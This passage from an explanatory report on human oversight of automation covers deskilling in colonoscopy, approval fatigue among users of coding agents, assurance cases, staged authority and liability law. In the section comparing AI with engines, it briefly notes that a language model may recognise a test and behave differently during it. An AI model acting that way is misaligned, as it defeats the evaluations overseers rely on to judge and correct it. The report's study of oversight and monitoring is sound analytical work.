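People may not notice that they need to. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises one study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and another in which announcing an update helped to repair trust after failures. An announcement that restores trust is useful only if the update has fixed the problem; otherwise it makes people's trust less accurate. A more informative notice would list the types of cases that the new version handles worse than the old one, which the developer can take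 from its own comparison of the two. The airline employee could then check those types of refunds from the first day.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to make sure the automation works. They also tend to automate the easy parts and leave the person with the parts they don't know how to automate.

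People who supervise automation tend to lose both vigilance and skill. Bainbridge drew on experiments showing that even motivated people start missing things after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. People who rarely do a task by hand also get slower and clumsier at it, and lose their sense of how the process normally behaves. More reliable automation makes both problems worse because people intervene less often and get less practice.

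Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, adds to the problem. It can affect even alert, skilled people if they treat the suggestion as a substitute for looking themselves. Reduced vigilance, lost skill and automation bias need different remedies. A break may restore vigilance but not a lost skill, and practice may restore the skill without stopping the person from deferring to the machine.

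### Doctors working without AI

Until recently there was little direct evidence that AI causes doctors to lose skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera and remove growths that could become cancerous. Late in 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the doctors did some examinations with it and others without it, depending on the date.

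The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

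This is an important warning, but the design can't show that AI caused the fall. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including 734 with AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors inspected the bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, identifies as a significant gap.

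In the same study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. If AI helps at all, something else must have lowered detection in the second period. The doctors' attention or skill may have declined, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

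A Norwegian trial tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
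|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last, so the trial found no lasting gain or loss of skill. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain between those periods disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, because the three with the lowest detection rates at the start did few examinations in the last period.

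The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and suggest that any loss may be temporary. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth might search less thoroughly when the boxes are missing, then regain the habit of searching carefully.

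Longer studies face the opposite difficulty, because doctors also improve with experience. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study "a reassuring signal". But the experience doctors gained over those three years could have hidden a loss of skill. A trial would separate the two effects if it randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, then tested them all without it.

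### Approval requests

Software agents create a new version of the vigilance problem. A pilot may watch for hours while nothing happens, but an agent's user gets constant requests for permission, nearly all of them harmless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Users are also trying to finish a job while supervising the agent, which produces plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can read them.

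Experienced programmers respond with shortcuts, according to Mitchell and colleagues. They treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts usually work, so people keep using them, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error.

The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of requests to run individual commands. This agreement rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because nearly all the commands may be safe. The agreement rate in the worked example has the same weakness.

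The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which checks each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

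The testers may have been less careful than real users because they had no projects of their own at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic ran the test to support a change to its own product. Its account also omits how many safe commands the testers and the classifier refused, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Even so, with a catch rate of only 13.6%, requests of this kind offer little protection by themselves, and the fall during long sessions is consistent with approval fatigue.

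Users also turn off permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point disabled permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. An approver who counts the permission system as a safeguard should find out how many users keep it on.

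Reviewer fatigue can make the agent worse, as well as the review. If developers use people's approvals to train an agent, approvals from tired reviewers may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries over accurate ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this risk but have not measured it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Developers should therefore independently check a sample of approvals before training an agent on them.

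### Comparing the remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen ways to support human reviewers. Most are still untested for supervising AI agents, but there is some evidence for the main ones.

The best-supported method is independent judgement, in which reviewers record their own answer before seeing the machine's so that it can't influence them. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which overreliance fell when people had to engage with a problem before deciding. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which combinations of people and AI systems did better than either alone because people and AI made different errors. This benefit shrinks when doctors start from the AI's diagnosis, because they are then more likely to repeat its errors.

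Reviewers also need independent information. Someone who reads only an agent's summary can't discover what it leaves out, just as Waymo's remote agent may not see a flashing light that the car's cameras have missed. A reviewer of refunds should be able to open the original booking and payment records. The main drawback is time, since the reviewer repeats much of the work. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance. An airline could require independent review only for large refunds and a random sample of small ones.

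Planting errors is a good way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. Anthropic's experiment planted one per session and exposed a weakness that the 97% approval rate could not. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. An employer needs about 90 planted errors to estimate a catch rate near 40% to within 10 percentage points. That takes about three months if a reviewer handles 100 outputs a day and one of them is planted, but a team can reach 90 much sooner by pooling its results.

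There is less evidence that planted errors keep people alert. They might help by making errors more common, but reviewers could also learn to recognise the planted errors and miss the real ones. The software must ensure that a planted error never takes effect if a reviewer approves it, as Anthropic did by changing only the text of the request. Mitchell and colleagues add that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results for other purposes. They suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

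Asking for fewer but more important approvals has indirect support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people can't approve every action in a long task, and recommends placing human decisions at defined points according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity. A user who spends ten seconds on each of 100 requests could instead spend more than three minutes on each of five. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual commands, which suggests they engage more with plans.

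But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they caught an error. No experiment described here has compared the errors that people catch under the two arrangements. A good plan can also contain a bad step, so a reviewer who approves only the plan depends on something else to check the steps. An automatic check could handle the routine commands and refer the irreversible ones to the user. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests make clear what an action would do and whether it can be reversed, and let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

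The evidence is mixed on whether regular practice without the machine prevents loss of skill. The Polish doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations after it was introduced, yet their detection rate in those examinations fell. If AI caused the fall, frequent unassisted work did not prevent it. Practice may do more for skills that people otherwise never use, such as flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had no training for that situation.

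Practice is also more useful when someone measures the results. A hospital that records how many growths each doctor finds without AI can notice and respond to a decline, whether the cause is lost skill, less careful searching or a crowded schedule. If the hospital records only the results with AI, it may not discover the decline until the system is out of service.

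## Approving the system for use, assigning responsibility and extending its authority

A hospital that records how well its doctors work without AI has one piece of the evidence it needs to approve an AI system. It may also have test results, a record of past failures and a monitor with a verified fallback. Someone then has to judge whether all this is enough. An assurance case makes that judgement easier to check by setting out a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

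### Building an assurance case

Regulators increasingly ask for a safety case. The UN's new rules for automated driving use that term, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, says a safety case contains claims, arguments and evidence. An approver also needs to know under what conditions the claims hold and what would invalidate them.

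After a suspected fall, the care robot asks whether to call an ambulance and calls one if nobody answers. Suppose its provider claims that the robot will fail to get help after at most 1% of serious falls, under conditions that include one resident, a single floor and a working telephone connection. The provider argues that the robot will get help unless one of four parts fails, and that each part rarely fails.

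| Part | Subclaim | Evidence (1,750 trials each) | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | The robot detects a serious fall | Falls staged by actors in furnished homes | An update to the fall detector |
| Person | Someone who needs help doesn't tell the robot to go away | Records of similar residents using an alarm service | The resident becomes confused |
| Transfer | The robot understands the answer and acts on it | Spoken answers in different voices and noisy rooms | A new television that drowns out speech |
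| Fallback | If nobody answers, the robot's call gets through | Staged falls with no reply | A change of telephone network |

Suppose no trial ends in failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper limit for each part is about 0.17%, or 0.7% in total. But each limit has only 95% confidence, so the confidence that all four hold could be as low as 80%. To be 95% confident in the total, the provider can require 98.75% confidence in each limit, which changes the rule from 3/*n* to about 4.4/*n*. Each limit is then 0.25% and the total is 1%. Adding the limits is valid even if the parts tend to fail together, but the trials must be independent and resemble real falls.

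### One missing link

All the fallback trials used a working telephone connection, as the conditions require. Suppose the connection in the resident's home is down 2% of the time. The four subclaims are still true under the stated conditions, but up to about 3% of serious falls could go without help, three times the claimed limit. The figure could be even higher, because a power cut can disable the connection and also make a fall more likely by leaving the resident walking in the dark.

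To fix this, the provider needs a fifth subclaim, not more staged falls. The subclaim is that someone will notice a lost connection and quickly restore it or arrange other help. The robot can't report a lost connection over that connection, so the provider's computer has to raise an alarm when the robot's regular signals stop. A second, battery-powered connection would also help.

A reviewer can find such gaps by asking, for each condition, how anyone would know if it stopped being true. The reviewer should be independent of the team that wrote the case, because people who want approval tend to look for evidence in favour. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had not identified the danger. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was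 safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork.

### Choosing a standard

The provider's 1% limit is easy to test, but many standards are not. The British consultation proposes that self-driving cars should be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The government cites research by Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. That is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver where they operate. But there is no agreed crash rate for careful and competent drivers, so nobody can calculate how many miles a car must drive to show that it matches them.

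The draft principles therefore describe behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. Testers can check these before a car goes on sale, but a car that behaves well in every test may still crash too often in untested situations. The principles don't cover the return of control to a person, which the government intends to address in other rules, so a case built only on the principles would lack the transfer subclaim.

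### Extending authority as evidence grows

The first assurance case for a new system may justify giving it only a little authority. The National Research Council committee wanted a system's authority to grow as confidence in it grew, and compared this approach with the rules for twin-engine airliners.

American rules once kept twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. The FAA began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 for aircraft and airlines that met stricter standards. Some of these aircraft may now fly more than five hours from an airport.

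A simple calculation shows why greater distance required better engines. Let λ be the chance that an engine shuts down in an hour of flight, and *t* the hours needed to reach an airport. If the engines fail independently, the chance per flight hour of losing one engine and then the other before landing is about

2λ²*t*

The FAA's standard for 120 minutes was 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, which gives one double failure in 100 million flight hours. Allowing 180 minutes with the same engines would have raised the risk by half. The FAA's standard for 180 minutes was 0.02 shutdowns, which lowers the risk to about one in 400 million.

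An airline can apply the same reasoning to an AI agent that pays refunds. Suppose the airline accepts an average loss of up to 50 cents per refund. If a mistake can cost no more than the spending limit, a $50 limit requires an error rate of at most 1%, and a $200 limit requires at most 0.25%. By the 3/*n* rule, the airline needs 300 refunds without a mistake to support the first rate and 1,200 to support the second.

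| Stage | What the agent may do | Criteria for entry | What triggers demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Propose refunds, which employees see only after making their own decision | The spending limits, log and fallback pass their tests | The log or a limit fails, which ends the trial |
| Small refunds | Pay up to $50 alone | 300 correct proposals in a row for each type of case | Two mistakes in a batch of 100 audited refunds, any payment over the limit, or an untested update |
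| Larger refunds | Pay up to $200 alone | 1,200 correct audited refunds in a row for each type of case | The same events |

The airline should judge the agent on its original proposals, because the final refunds include employees' corrections. Once the agent pays refunds without employee review, the airline has to audit a random sample of them, because customers are unlikely to complain when they receive too much.

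Demotion should need less evidence than promotion, because a needless demotion takes some staff time but wrong refunds continue when demotion is late. An agent with a 0.2% error rate would trigger the two-mistake rule in about 2% of batches, and one with a 5% error rate would trigger it in about 96%. The airline must also keep enough skilled employees to take the work back.

British law will allow demotion on even weaker evidence. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the responsible government minister may suspend a self-driving car's authorisation without the company's agreement while investigating a suspected problem. A single traffic infraction can be sufficient grounds. The minister may instead restrict the authorisation, for example by excluding the roads where the problem occurred.

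### Where the comparison with engines fails

An engine wears out in ways engineers can study, but it doesn't learn to work differently. The FAA also approves long flights for a specific combination of aircraft and engine, maintained to a set standard. A retrained AI model is more like a new engine design, so it should not automatically be given the same authority as its predecessor.

A record of easy cases is also weak evidence about hard ones. Suppose the refund agent has handled 10,000 refunds without a mistake, but only 20 involved tickets from a partner airline. The upper limit on its error rate for partner tickets is about 14%. If a new partnership raises their share to 20% of refunds, those tickets alone could produce an overall error rate of 2.8%. The table therefore requires a separate count for each type of case.

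Engines have had the same problem. In April 2018 the FAA reduced the diversion-time limit for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140, because certain compressor blades in their Rolls-Royce engines could vibrate and crack at high thrust. The engines rarely ran at high thrust for long in ordinary flight, but if one failed, the other might have to do so for hours. The remaining engine was therefore most likely to fail when the aircraft depended on it completely, and millions of routine hours had revealed little of this risk.

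The formula's assumption that failures are independent can also be wrong. In 2001 a fuel leak stopped both engines of an Air Transat Airbus over the Atlantic, and the crew glided to the Azores without loss of life. Similarly, two agents built on the same model can share a fault. A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which an engine can't do.

The comparison supports giving a system more authority only after it has performed well. It gives less support for judging performance by hours of operation, unless those hours include the hard cases and the system has not changed.

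### Recording who was in control

When something goes wrong, investigators need to know who had authority at that moment. UN guidance on recorders for automated vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires a time-stamped record each time a driving feature turns on or off or the car leaves its operational domain.

Those records can show who was in control, but not whether that person could have prevented the accident. To determine that, investigators also need a log of any handover request, the information on display, the person's inputs, the confirmation that control had passed, and the software version. In the Waymo school-bus case, they would also want the images that the remote agent saw and the time the agent had to answer. The clocks in the car and the remote centre must agree. If they differ by two seconds, an answer that came before the car moved may seem to have come after.

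Under British law, the log of whether the person or the car was driving can determine whether the person committed an offence. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone in a position to control an authorised car while it drives itself. With some exceptions, this person is not criminally liable for how the car drives.

| What happened | Is the person protected? | What the log must show |
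|---|---|---|
| The car hit another vehicle while driving itself | Yes | The feature was on at the moment of the offence |
| The car headed for a barrier, and the person took the wheel 0.8 seconds before impact | Yes, if the car's earlier driving caused the crash and the person then drove as a careful and competent driver would | The moment of transfer, the car's earlier path and the person's steering and braking |
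| The person ignored a handover request, and the crash came after the time allowed | No, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of a response | The request, the end of the period and what the car did next |

A log accurate only to the nearest second might not settle the second case. The person must also prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the time for taking over had not run out. But the manufacturer will usually hold the best evidence. The Act allows regulations that make companies share data with public authorities and businesses such as insurers, but it does not expressly mention an accused driver. Those regulations should give the driver access to the data, because the protection may be hard to use without it.

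### Blaming nobody, or the wrong person

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People usually blame someone only for what that person could foresee and control. The maker of a learning machine can't predict everything it will learn, and its user can't control each action, so blaming either may be unfair.

The argument's weak point is its assumption about how much a person must foresee to be responsible. A provider can't predict that its care robot will learn to give a reminder at 9:10, but it can predict that a badly timed dose might cause harm, and it decides how far the robot may move the reminder. It can fairly answer for the limit it set, or for setting none. A gap in responsibility may remain when a company took every reasonable precaution and harm that nobody could have expected still occurred, but the same is true of machines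 that don't learn.

Victims can also receive compensation without anyone being found at fault. The EU's new product liability directive, due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. Under a 2018 law in Britain, if an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then seek the money from whoever was responsible.

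The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite problem, in which blame falls on the wrong person. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had set the car's original emergency braking to switch off when Uber's own system was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone.

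Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez, the operator, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame because she had neglected her job. But Uber had designed a job that depended on hours of unbroken attention, which people are bad at, and had removed safeguards against a lapse. The NTSB's division of responsibility fits the facts better than the criminal outcome does. It named the operator's inattention as the immediate cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

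### When human control is meaningful

Meaningful human control is an attempt to avoid both problems. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

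Uber's car failed the tracking condition because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The tracing condition doesn't have to be met by the person in the driver's seat. Engineers who know about a weakness and managers who decide to accept it may satisfy this condition better than an operator with only brief training.

The two conditions are too abstract for an approver to test directly, but if a case relies on a person to stop a mistake, the approver can check whether that person has the necessary information, skill, time and power. For example, an employee who must approve 400 refunds in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, the employee can check only 120 and must approve the other 280 without a proper check. The airline could hire more reviewers or send them only the riskiest cases. Otherwise, it should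 accept that the agent is deciding and take responsibility for the agent's decisions.

### British immunity and European oversight

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act take different approaches to the person who shares control with a machine.

| | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Article 14 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Self-driving road vehicles | High-risk AI, such as systems for hiring or credit scoring |
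| The person's role | Take control when the car asks | Monitor the system, and be able to disregard its output or stop it |
| The company's role | Keep the car safe and legal while it drives itself | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| Protection for the person | Immunity from driving offences while the car drives itself, with exceptions | None in the article itself |

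Under the British Act, a car travels "autonomously" only if nobody has to monitor it in order to intervene immediately. If the car may ask the person to take over, the government must set rules to ensure, as far as practicable, that users with disabilities can perceive the request and that everyone has enough time to respond. The car must keep driving safely while it waits, and deal safely with a person who never responds.

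Article 14 relies more on the overseer. It requires designers to help overseers understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, but a warning about that bias may not prevent it. The testers who refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had the power to refuse the rest. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that "Nobody says who exactly the person is." She is right that the wording is general, and a company could meet it on paper by naming a qualified employee who has 72 seconds per case.

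The British approach is better when a machine can reach safety by itself, because it doesn't hold a person responsible for something they can't reliably do. A hiring system has no equivalent of stopping safely at the roadside, and it may reject a good applicant without anyone noticing. Human review is more useful there, as long as reviewers have time to look at the original application.

The two laws will rarely govern the same machine. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, Article 14 does not apply directly to AI in products such as cars and aircraft. Regulators instead add similar requirements to each industry's rules. The amendment moved machinery into this group of products. A care robot might therefore come under the machinery rules, or directly under Article 14 if it counts as a medical device. An airline's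 refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 would not cover it at all.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

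Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could therefore keep an old system outside the rules by not changing it, while a competitor that improved its system would have to comply. For a system that learns, it may be hard to tell when its design has changed.

### What regulators will and will not approve

European rules for AI in aviation are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Its draft third concept paper followed in June 2026 and covers advanced automation (Level 3) and reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August. EASA described both documents as proposals in a September conference paper.

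The same paper recommends matching the evidence to how much people rely on the system. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it should have it if people act on that output unchecked. EASA also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask, among other questions, who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

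Britain can't authorise self-driving cars under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 until Parliament approves the safety principles, which the government published in draft in June 2026. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that a separate consultation on the wider rules closed in March and that the government has not yet published its response. A narrower route is already open for automated passenger services, such as driverless taxis, because the part of the Act on permits for them came into force on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

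| Field | What can get approval or operate now | What has no settled route yet |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Conventional automation, including emergency autoland; AI that stays fixed in service, case by case | AI that keeps learning in flight; advanced automation based on AI |
| Road vehicles | Automated lane keeping under UN Regulation 157; driverless taxis in some American cities; permits for passenger services in Britain | Privately owned self-driving cars in Britain; approval under the new UN regulation, which the British government expects to take effect in early 2027 |
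| Medical devices in the US | Fixed AI, and updates that follow an authorised change control plan | Learning without agreed limits |
| Ordinary software agents | Most uses, usually without prior approval | Not applicable |

Regulators are most willing to approve a system whose behaviour stays fixed or changes within limits they have agreed in advance. They are least prepared for one that keeps learning while it makes decisions that could kill someone.

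Ordinary software agents are the exception, because their operators can often deploy them without asking a regulator. If an airline lets an agent pay refunds, the airline itself has to approve the agent. It can still require an assurance case, and the manager whose budget depends on the agent's savings should not sign it.
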